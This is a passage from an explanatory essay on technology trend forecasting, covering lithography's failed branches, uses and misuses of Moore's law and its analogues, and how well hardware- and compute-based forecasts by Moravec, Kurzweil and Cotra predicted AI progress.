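Lithography also had many failed branches. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, in Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, counted at least 11 attempts to introduce a new kind of printing machine. X-ray machines went on sale in 1978 but never entered mainstream production, largely because nobody could make suitable masks at a competitive cost. Electron beams were too slow for anything but specialised work, and ion beams never reached the market.

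Adner and Kapoor conclude that the weakest link limits the pace, much as a bottleneck does in McNerney and colleagues' model. Machines using 248-nanometre light took 12 years to dominate the market, and their sales rose sharply only after chemists had solved the main problems with the resist.

In the late 1990s the industry again expected optical printing to end soon. Griff Resor, writing in the trade press, listed four possible successors: electron projection, ion projection, X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of about 13 nanometres. According to Nanowerk (2014), the industry expected EUV in about 2005 or 2006, and 157-nanometre light in the meantime. Instead, manufacturers made the 157-nanometre machines unnecessary by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which shortens the wavelength of 193-nanometre light to about 134 nanometres.

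EUV continued to be late. In 2012, a TSMC executive quoted in New Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales, technology progress* expected to fix EUV's problems within two years. A year later, leading chip makers were still preparing for both EUV and the alternative, printing each layer in several exposures with existing machines, according to *Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013). *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that the first commercial electronics made with EUV came out in 2019. That was at least 13 years later than expected in the late 1990s.

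Sceptics didn't forecast the winner well either. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, Pease (2005) argued that a new method must be ten times better to displace an established one. He saw no prospect of replacing optical printing within a decade and called the pursuit of 13-nanometre extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light irrational. He was right about the decade but wrong about EUV, which manufacturers now use to make all the most advanced AI chips.

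By Jones's measure, density stayed fairly close to its old trend until 2009, even though the expected new printing method had not arrived. Forecasters who extended the density trend therefore did much better than those who tried to pick the next method. The delay may still have raised costs, because printing a layer in several exposures takes more steps. This is one plausible reason processing a given area of silicon became more expensive at Intel's 2014 node.

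The industry now has fewer alternatives if something goes wrong. A single company, ASML, supplies all the EUV machines, and only five chip makers use them in high-volume production, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV’s future looks even brighter*. In the example of five competing designs, having only one design would reduce the chance of progress in each generation from 92% to 40%.

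## How has Moore's law been used and misused as a comparison?

Moore's law is a sound comparison when people use it to plan ahead, to set a rate that other forecasts must beat, or to look for similar trends in other data. It misleads when people take it as evidence that something else will improve at the same rate. Ray Kurzweil, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia have all used it to support claims much broader than Moore's. Some of those claims are partly true, but they need evidence from the technologies they describe.

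### Planning, baselines and data

A company can use an expected fall in prices to decide what to build before the product is affordable. In a comment below Karpf's *Silicon Valley is the Church of Moore's Law* (2023), a programmer recalls the database researcher Jim Gray's advice to find something expensive whose price should fall steeply and build a business that uses far too much of it.

Suppose a service needs $8 of computing per customer each year, and each customer will pay $2 a year. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the service stops losing money after four years, having lost about $9 per customer. If the cost takes four years to halve, the service loses money for eight years and the loss is about $19. Anyone planning such a service therefore needs to know how fast the price of computing halves, which can differ a lot from how fast the number of components on a chip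 doubles.

Moore's law can also be a baseline. In a 2018 speech quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's graphics processors (GPUs) had made simulations of molecules run 25 times faster in five years, whereas Moore's law would have given a factor of ten. A factor of ten assumes doubling every 18 months. Moore's own two-year doubling period would give only 5.7. Intel's desktop processors improved by 17 to 25% a year on Flamm's figures up to 2016, which would give a factor of two to three over five years. Huang therefore chose a demanding baseline and his chips still beat it, though on a single kind of calculation.

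The law has also encouraged people to collect data on other technologies, such as Rob Carlson's curves for DNA and Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost histories. A reader of The Chip Letter adds linear programming, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources, and says it improved even faster than chips from 1988 to 2004. Collecting such data doesn't require assuming that other technologies behave like chips, and 13 of Farmer and Lafond's 66 showed no clear improvement.

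### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made the most general claim, arguing in a 2001 essay that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process, including both life and technology. In his account, each stage provides better tools for creating the next, so the pace keeps rising. Success also attracts more resources, which increases the growth rate itself. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

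A rate that doubles every ten years gives, over a century,

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years of progress,

and Kurzweil also expected the doublings to speed up, so the arithmetic is about right. The trouble is that a "year of progress" has no agreed unit when it refers to technology as a whole. Richard Jones objects in *Moore's Law, past and future* that technology isn't a single thing with a single rate. At any time some technologies are accelerating, others are stagnating and a few may be going backwards. The top speed of crewed vehicles, for example, has hardly changed since 1969.

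Computing does have a unit, and Kurzweil gave a formula for it:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Differentiating this gives the doubling time in any year. It falls from 49 months in 1900 to 27 months in 1950, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2025.

The early part fits Kurzweil's record of computing before the chip, which begins with the mechanical machines of the 1890 American census. That record is good evidence that computing improved exponentially for decades before Moore's law, but weaker evidence that the growth rate was rising. Kurzweil used 49 "famous" machines and gave no rule for choosing them. If they were spread evenly over the century, only about eight would fall between 1950 and 1966, when he says the doubling time was two years.

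Later growth doesn't seem to have followed Kurzweil's formula. Epoch AI, a research group quoted by The Chip Letter, found that the performance of chips used for AI, measured on 16-bit arithmetic, doubled every 2.5 years from 2008 to 2025. Flamm's figures for Intel's desktop processors show even slower growth. Neither series measures speed per dollar, so they test the formula only indirectly. But both grew much more slowly than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported in 2001, and under his formula growth should have kept speeding up.

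Kurzweil's larger mistake was to treat a regularity as a law of nature. He expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019, but he attributed it to the evolution of technology, not just to industry goals, and wrote of the exponential growth of computing as a whole that "we can confidently predict its continuation". Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum that Moore's law describes collective behaviour. If the world economy broke down or the market for microprocessors disappeared, companies would have neither the money nor the motive to keep improving chips. Mody compares Moore's law with economists' laws of supply and demand, which also depend partly on materials and partly on what large numbers of people want. He borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's description of economics as "an engine, not a camera", because people who believe in the trend help to produce it.

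The evidence that belief in Moore's law made chips improve faster is mixed. Mody's objection to treating it as a law of nature doesn't depend on that evidence, because it requires only that progress needs continued investment. Kurzweil could reply that investment is part of his feedback loop, since better computers attract more money. That may be true of computing, but a forecaster applying the comparison to another field would then need evidence that the same loop exists there.

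Karpf, who studied decades of *Wired* magazine, thinks the belief also serves a political purpose. If the pace of technology is fixed and very fast, governments can't keep up and may as well not interfere. One of his readers replies that money explains the industry's behaviour better than belief does. Either way, the assumption of a fixed pace suits companies that want less regulation, so it deserves extra scrutiny when they make it.

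### Huang's law

Journalists turned Huang's remark into "Huang's law". SHINE's *Nvidia predicts doubling of AI performance* reports Nvidia's version, in which GPUs double their AI performance every year. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, expected this to continue "for the foreseeable future". By 2023 Dally could point to a single chip running a trained AI model 1,000 times as fast as one could about a decade earlier. Merritt's *Heeding Huang’s Law*, on Nvidia's blog, gives Dally's breakdown of the gain. The factors multiply to 1,000, so the shares in the table are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

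| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 37% |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping calculations that hardly affect the result | 2 | 10% |

The largest factor comes from calculating with less precise numbers. AI models turned out to work well with them, so Nvidia moved from 32-bit numbers towards 16-bit and 8-bit ones. The number of steps needed to multiply two numbers by the ordinary school method is proportional to the square of their length, so numbers a quarter as long need about a sixteenth as many.

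This is an example of switching metrics when the first one slows. Without the gain from shorter number formats, the improvement from 2012 to 2023 is 62.5-fold, or a doubling every 22 months, which is close to Moore's law. The switch was legitimate for Nvidia's customers, who want answers from AI models and don't care how many bits each number has. It was much less useful to someone simulating the weather, who may need the precision. It would be a mistake to join the two measures and extend the combined line, because number formats can't keep getting shorter forever. Another 16-fold gain of the same kind would take 8-bit numbers down to 2 bits.

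Joel Hruska, a technology journalist, argued in 2020 that Huang's law didn't exist. The Chip Letter lists his reasons: it depended on Moore's law, it was at most eight years old, and engineers were using up the easy improvements. Manufacturing supplied only 13% of the growth in the table, which largely answers his first point. The third looks stronger. Nvidia's figures show a 317-fold gain from November 2012 to May 2020, a doubling about every 11 months, but reaching 1,000-fold by 2023 implies a doubling about every 22 months after that. The later period covers only one new generation of chips, so the slowdown could be chance.

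Moore's early trend, like Huang's law, relied on human ingenuity, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* doubts that ingenuity is predictable enough to base a law on. In 1975, Moore predicted a slowdown because he thought the ingenuity was nearly used up. The same reasoning suggests slower growth for Huang's law too, unless engineers find new savings as large as those from the number formats.

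The Chip Letter settles on a weaker claim, that AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin. This is more plausible than yearly doubling, but it is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify how quickly the margin should shrink.

### Cheaper genomes and more expensive drugs

A component can improve enormously without making the final product better or cheaper. Reading the first human genome had cost about $3 billion by 2000. By 2013 the price of reading a genome was approaching $1,000, but medicine had improved far more slowly.

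In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. The total fall was about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

Scannell and his colleagues suggested several causes. A new drug has to be better than existing ones, which are often good and cheap. Regulators became more cautious after each safety failure. Companies also relied on fast laboratory screening, which may be poor at identifying drugs that work in patients. If so, faster screening mostly produces more candidates that fail in expensive trials.

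If reading DNA accounts for 2% of the cost of developing a drug, making sequencing free saves 2%. Free sequencing could still be worth far more if it helped researchers choose better drugs to test, but that benefit has to be measured in drugs or patients' health rather than the price of a genome.

Eroom's law is also an imperfect measure, because it counts approvals and so gives a cure for a common disease the same weight as a slight improvement on an existing pill. Nor was the decline bound to continue. In 2020 a group that included Scannell reported that it had stopped around 2010.

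Drug development is also more like chip development than the name "Eroom's law" suggests. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the productivity of chip research halved about every ten years, almost as fast as Scannell's measure for drugs. The units differ, since Bloom's estimate is based on percentage growth in chip density and Scannell's on the number of drugs. But both fields needed much more research for each further step. Chip makers had rapidly growing sales to pay for it, so the number of transistors kept doubling. Eroom's law and the research spending behind Moore's law are therefore both good counterexamples to the idea that technology progresses automatically.

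### Altman's "Moore's Law for Everything"

Altman published the essay "Moore's Law for Everything" in 2021. According to nishio's online notes, also titled *Moore's Law for Everything*, he argued that sufficiently powerful AI will join the workforce and push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. Because labour is a large part of what goods and services cost, their prices would fall too. Altman admitted that housing, health care and education had become much more expensive, but expected construction robots, AI doctors and AI teachers to change that. He said technology could bring about a world in which the price of everything halves every two years.

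Altman did propose a cause, so he was doing more than extrapolating a trend. But his rate, a halving of prices every two years, comes from chips, where prices fell because manufacturers could fit more transistors into the same area of silicon. His argument about labour doesn't imply that rate or any other fixed rate.

Housing shows how much this matters. In the same essay Altman assumed that the value of American land would roughly double in ten years. Suppose that land is a third of the cost of a house and that everything else halves every two years. After ten years the cost is

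(2/3) / 32 + (1/3) × 2 ≈ 0.69

of what it was. The house is 31% cheaper, while a true Moore's law would have made it 97% cheaper. The item that doesn't get cheaper soon makes up nearly the whole price.

Altman later made some of these exceptions explicit. Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments* describes a blog post in which he expected many goods to become much cheaper but land to become more expensive. Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter* covers a later talk in which he called AI "massively deflationary", except where public policy gets in the way, such as home building in San Francisco.

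The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the exceptions are much larger. Fortune (2023) quotes his view that technological innovation is "virtually forbidden" in large parts of the economy, including education, health care and housing, and that this is why their prices keep rising. If he is right, cheap AI labour would do little to lower those prices until the rules changed. If wages are the main cause, Altman's argument is stronger. We can't tell from the record of chip prices which of them is right.

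### Fifteen, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years

Altman also claimed that technology as a whole follows an exponential curve. As evidence, he compared the present with the world 15 years earlier (hardly any smartphones), 150 years earlier (no home electricity), 1,500 years earlier (no industrial machines) and 15,000 years earlier (no agriculture).

Karpf calls 15 years "an awkward anchor point", because Altman would have had little to cite if he had chosen ten. The spacing of Altman's dates (15, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 years ago) is a bigger problem. The gaps between them are 135, 1,350 and 13,500 years, so a writer who names one great change per gap will always find that changes come ten times as often in each later gap. The method would have given the same result in 1721 or 1521, and it gives this result even if progress was perfectly steady, because the longest gaps contain many changes that the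 writer leaves out.

Karpf instead divides history into equal 40-year periods, and doubts that innovation was faster in 1980–2020, the period of the personal computer, the web and the smartphone, than in the periods before it. This is a fairer way to choose dates, but the choice of inventions is still subjective. For instance, he puts the telephone in 1900–1940, although Bell and Gray filed patent papers for it in 1876. One of his readers complains that he never defines what would make a period special.

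Progress over the last 15,000 years almost certainly sped up, since world output per person stayed low for most of that time and then rose steeply after 1800. Altman's conclusion about the long run may therefore be right, even though his four dates can't establish it. Karpf's view that innovation has slowed needs some updating, because he published it in November 2023 and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

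### Moore's Law of Mad Science

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, coined a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* treats it as tongue-in-cheek, which seems right, because it isn't based on data. Yudkowsky took only the 18-month interval from the popular version of Moore's law, not the doubling.

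Taken literally, the joke has an odd consequence. IQ scores are scaled to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the minimum is 160 today, about 250,000 people in a world of eight billion are clever enough. After 22 and a half years the minimum is 145 and the number is about 11 million. A steady fall in the threshold can therefore produce a steep rise in the number of dangerous people, at least on paper. (IQ tests aren't reliable at such high scores.)

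Intelligence may also be the wrong thing to measure. One reader of Schneier on Security (2015), a computer security blog, thinks he could learn enough from the internet to design a nuclear bomb but could never get the materials. For weapons like these, a useful trend would track the cost of the scarcest ingredient. Yudkowsky's phrase is still a useful reminder to ask which dangerous abilities are becoming easier to acquire, and for whom, as long as nobody uses its rate in a forecast.

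### Should the comparison be retired?

The journalist Andrian Kreye wants people to stop using Moore's law as a model of progress. In Edge's *Moore's Law*, he argues that it makes the history of digital technology look like a single line, when scientific, social and political changes happen side by side and can rarely be measured. Researchers at MIT told him in the late 1980s that how many other computers a machine was connected to would matter more than how many transistors it had. Social networks later had very different effects in different countries. He writes that the curve creates an "illusion of predictability" about the course of history. He also worries that when transistors stop shrinking, people will wrongly conclude that digital progress is over.

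Kreye is right that we can learn very little about politics or society from component counts. His worry about the end of the law is reasonable too, since performance on AI tasks kept rising quickly while transistors were shrinking more slowly. But people can be overconfident without extrapolating from a curve. Kreye repeated an expectation that quantum computers would become a reality within three to five years, and more than a decade later they still haven't displaced ordinary ones.

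The Chip Letter replies that technology "laws" are often useful ways of thinking about the world, even if they don't always hold, and this reply would apply to Kreye as well. Huang's law, for example, led Dally to publish a breakdown of where the 1,000-fold gain came from, which anyone can now use to argue that the growth will slow. A comparison is worth keeping if it leads people to collect and publish such figures, but it does the harm Kreye describes when people use it in place of them.

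### Questions for any "Moore's law for X"

Five questions address most of these errors, and a claim by Altman illustrates their use. In February 2025 he wrote, as quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that Moore's law, at "2x every 18 months", was far weaker. His example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a short piece of text) between OpenAI's models GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

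- What is measured? Altman wrote about the cost of a given level of AI, but his example compares the prices of two different models. A forecaster would need a test showing that both could do the same work, and would have to remember that a company can cut its price without cutting its costs.
- Over how many doublings? A 150-fold fall is about seven halvings, which sounds like a long record. They all happened within about a year and a half, though, so the trend had not yet had to survive a recession or a change of design. It is best to ask for the number of years as well.
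- Who chose the points? Altman runs the company that set both prices. At tenfold a year, the price should have fallen about 32-fold in a year and a half, so his example is nearly five times as impressive as his own rule.
- What drives it? Faster chips, smaller models, better software and lower profit margins can all reduce the price of a token. Some of these gains can be repeated many times, but a company can give up its profit margin only once.
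- What would end it? Running a model takes electricity, and in the same post Altman named the cost of energy as a limit on the price of many goods. Unless electricity gets cheaper too, the price of a token can keep falling tenfold a year only while engineers keep reducing the energy that each token needs.

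## How well did computing power predict progress in AI?

Since the 1970s, forecasters have tried to date human-level AI by asking when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become affordable. Enough time has passed to check their hardware forecasts. Hans Moravec's were good, while Ray Kurzweil's were too high by a factor of several hundred or more. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do are for dates still in the future. Growth in computing power has driven much of AI's progress since 2010, but cheaper chips explain only a small part of that progress. Companies also spent far more on each model, and researchers found ways to get better results from the same amount of computation.

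### From a retina to a date

The argument needs three premises:

- The brain performs a certain number of operations per second, which we can estimate.
- The price of an operation will keep falling at about its past rate.
- Human-level AI will arrive at about the time when that many operations become affordable.

The brain estimate and the price trend together give a date for hardware. A date for AI also requires the last premise, but people have often quoted hardware dates as if they were dates for AI.

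In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled how he came to the argument in the early 1970s. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only ideas. McCarthy joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was working on robot vision and could see that his computer was much too slow even for that.

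His best-known estimate starts with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained, a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

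The weak step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13, the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers according to his essay *The Universal Robot*. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12.

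A hundredfold disagreement sounds fatal, but exponential growth makes it less serious:

change in date = doubling time × log₂(factor).

A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. This is about a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a purpose-built machine. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so he could have explained almost any other ratio the same way.

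In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In 1998 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines with 10^14 instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, two decades or more after he expected hardware that fast to cost $1,000.

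### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil assumed that the brain does more computation and that computing prices fall faster. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2020. He repeated this in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered the estimate to 10^16 and gave a date of about 2023. He also estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10^19 calculations per second, which by his formula delays the date only to about 2031.

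Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient." He expected people to have largely mastered the software by 2029, mainly by copying the brain, because brain scanning was improving exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that he never worked out how many years this trend implied, so it doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

Ray Kurzweil dated the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, to 2045, when he expected the world to be adding a billion times the computing power of all human brains every year. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, and expected the world to be adding that much computing power every year by the early 2030s. As AI Impacts notes, he doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion times human capacity, and a threshold equal to human capacity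 would have brought the date forward by more than a decade.

### Checking the hardware forecasts

Moravec's supercomputer arrived early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10^13 operations per second.

To check the $1,000 forecasts, we need the price of computing. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2022 that 2020 hardware provided nearly 10^18 operations per dollar. If the hardware was used for three years, $1,000 bought about 10^13 operations per second. If that amount has doubled every 2.5 years, as she assumed, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10^13 operations per second in 2026.

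| Forecast | Operations per second for $1,000 | Due | Rough result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 2030 | Reached about 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s | Half reached by 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2020 | Too high by a factor of 2,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 2023 | Too high by a factor of 400 |

These results could easily be off by a factor of several, because they mix different kinds of operation and different ways of counting costs. Kurzweil's forecasts miss by much more. Even if we count the 16-fold gain that Nvidia got from shorter number formats, the 2005 forecast is about 27 times too high. His formula required 22 doublings between 2000 and 2023. If its figure for 2000 was right, only about 13 took place, or one every 21 months, which is much closer to Moore's law than to his accelerating version.

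The capability forecasts are harder to score. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human) by 2029, and Moravec's date is 2050. Accurate hardware forecasts are some reason to trust Moravec's method for predicting hardware, but they don't show whether his assumption about how long the software would take was right.

### Cotra's biological anchors

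Cotra (2020) changed the question from how much computing power it takes to run a brain to how much it takes to train an AI model. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she defined on the podcast AXRP (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

She had no direct way to know how much training such a model would need, so she made several guesses based on biology. The table gives the median and weight of each, as summarised by Epoch AI. For comparison, training the language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

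| Anchor | Operations to train the model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

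The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all of these are much too low. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Short, medium and long refer to how much experience the model needs before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. That amount ranges from one second to about 30 years, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

She then asked when somebody could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* puts the resulting chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

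In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. Her main reason, which had little to do with the price of computing, was that she now thought a model good enough to automate AI research would be sufficient, since it could speed up everything else. She expected such a model to be cheaper to train.

### Training compute grew much faster than Moore's law

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the training compute of the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 11.5-fold a year. Many people quoted this as a new Moore's law, but the trend did not last. Epoch AI later judged the estimate too aggressive and found evidence that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published the analysis.

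Growth in training compute soon fell far short of doubling every 3.4 months. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, eight times as many as GPT-3, which came out 23 months earlier. If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, PaLM would have taken more than 100 times as many operations as GPT-3.

Growth has still been very fast. More recent figures from Epoch AI, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, put it at 3.6-fold a year, or a doubling every six and a half months. These figures combine data for 2020 to 2025 with projections from companies' plans.

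To see how much of this comes from better chips, suppose that the price of an operation halves every 2.5 years. A dollar then buys 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 1.32 times as much computing each year. Everything else has to supply

3.6 / 1.32 ≈ 2.7-fold growth a year.

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for 22% of the growth. Most of the other 78% comes from higher spending, and some from longer training runs. If computing prices halved every two years instead, cheaper computing would account for 27%.

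| Trend | Growth per year | Growth in five years | Growth per year not due to cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Compute* | 11.5-fold | 200,000-fold | 8.7-fold |
| Epoch AI's recent figures | 3.6-fold | 600-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Doubling every two years | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 1.07-fold |

The last column suggests why the 3.4-month doubling could not last. At that rate, the cost of a training run would have grown from $10 million to about $500 billion in five years. At the recent rate, it grows to about $1.5 billion, which a large company can pay. As with Moore's law, the trend has stayed steep because people put in exponentially more money.

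### The assumption that went wrong

Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending have held up well, according to Astral Codex Ten, but her forecast of algorithmic efficiency has not. Algorithmic efficiency is measured by how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and estimates of how fast it improves vary widely:

| Evidence | Time to halve the computing needed | Gain per year |
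|---|---|---|
| Six kinds of software studied by Katja Grace in 2013 | 13–36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 24–36 months | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Epoch AI's recent figure for advanced models | 7–8 months | 3.0-fold |

Over six years, the slowest of these rates gives a fourfold gain and the fastest about 730-fold. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. Engineers had already found the easy savings in image recognition, but many remained in the most advanced models. The fastest rate is hard to verify, because few people would pay to train an old design at today's scale just to measure how poorly it performs.

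Cotra relied mainly on the image recognition study but assumed slower progress than it found, because researchers could optimise directly for a simple test but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

"Effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grows 10.7-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures, compared with the 3.6-fold that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra's forecast. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 give about 2.5-fold, so the 3.6-fold figure probably includes the faster growth she expected before then. Cheaper chips account for only about 12% of the 10.7-fold growth.

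The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. If transformative AI needs 10^12 times as much effective compute as GPT-3, which is close to the middle of Cotra's anchors, it would arrive 12 / log₁₀(g) years after 2020, where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
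| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

More elaborate models give similar dates. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up its own development, and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, the estimate moved to 2030.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model for using single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithmic progress. The table supports his criticism, since varying the growth rates alone within plausible limits moves the date by 18 years. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. This is only partly fair, because falling prices account for less than a third of the growth that Cotra assumed after 2025. But he also noticed that her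 forecast of algorithmic progress, the number that mattered most, came from one paper about image recognition.

Astral Codex Ten treats Cotra's median forecast as about 20 years too late. That may be right, but the comparison is with newer forecasts, because nobody has built transformative AI by her definition. The newer date of about 2030 depends on the same guess about how much computing power is needed.

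### What more computing buys

Compute-based forecasts assume that larger training runs produce better models. The best evidence for this is a set of regularities called scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its prediction error is high when it gives the correct continuation a low probability. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that, when other things are not holding the model back, error falls roughly as

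error = constant × C^(−0.05),

where C is training compute. This has the same form as Wright's law, with computing in place of cumulative production. Ten times as much compute lowers the error by 11%, and halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that would take nearly 11 years.

A developer also has to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Cotra used Kaplan and colleagues' results to assume that the text should grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in their Chinchilla paper that text and parameters should grow in proportion. A model 1,000 times larger would then need 1,000 times as much text instead of about 250 times, so training it would take about four times as much compute as Cotra's assumption implied.

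Readers of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* disagreed about what a better scaling law meant for her forecast. If a transformative model must be as large as a brain, it needs more training than she had thought, which moves the date later. But if it only has to perform as well as a brain, a smaller model trained on more text may be enough, which would move the date earlier. The scaling law therefore can't settle the date without an assumption about whether the model must match a brain's size or only its performance.

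Predicting useful abilities from prediction error is harder still. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Average error also covers every kind of text, so a model can lower it by predicting names and punctuation better without getting better at mathematics.

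Cotra acknowledged that her framework had left her very unsure about near-term AI abilities. Anchoring on brain size amounts to asking how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for programming. Her more recent forecasts relied on measured performance, such as the length of tasks that models can complete, but progress has still surprised her. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software engineering seemed much too conservative a month later.

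### Does the brain tell us what an unknown algorithm needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation AI needs depends on an algorithm nobody has discovered yet, not on how much the brain uses. A better algorithm might need far less, but nobody can say how much less until someone finds it. He thought we could predict that people would eventually build human-level AI, but not when they would do it.

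Yudkowsky opened with an imaginary Moravec who announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. This is unfair to the real Moravec, who forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power in 2010, and that forecast came true early. But AI did not arrive with the hardware, which supports Yudkowsky's main point. A machine with 10^13 operations per second existed in 2004, and nobody knew how to make it think.

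Defenders of Cotra's method reply that it doesn't need to identify the algorithm. If the methods of 2020 would work with enough computing power, the date when that much becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a better algorithm could only make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky answered that we should expect better algorithms to be discovered over 30 years, so Cotra's median date was predictably too late. Newer forecasts suggest he was right that it was too late, but not quite for the reason he gave. Astral Codex Ten finds that no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra extrapolated, and that progress within it was faster than she assumed.

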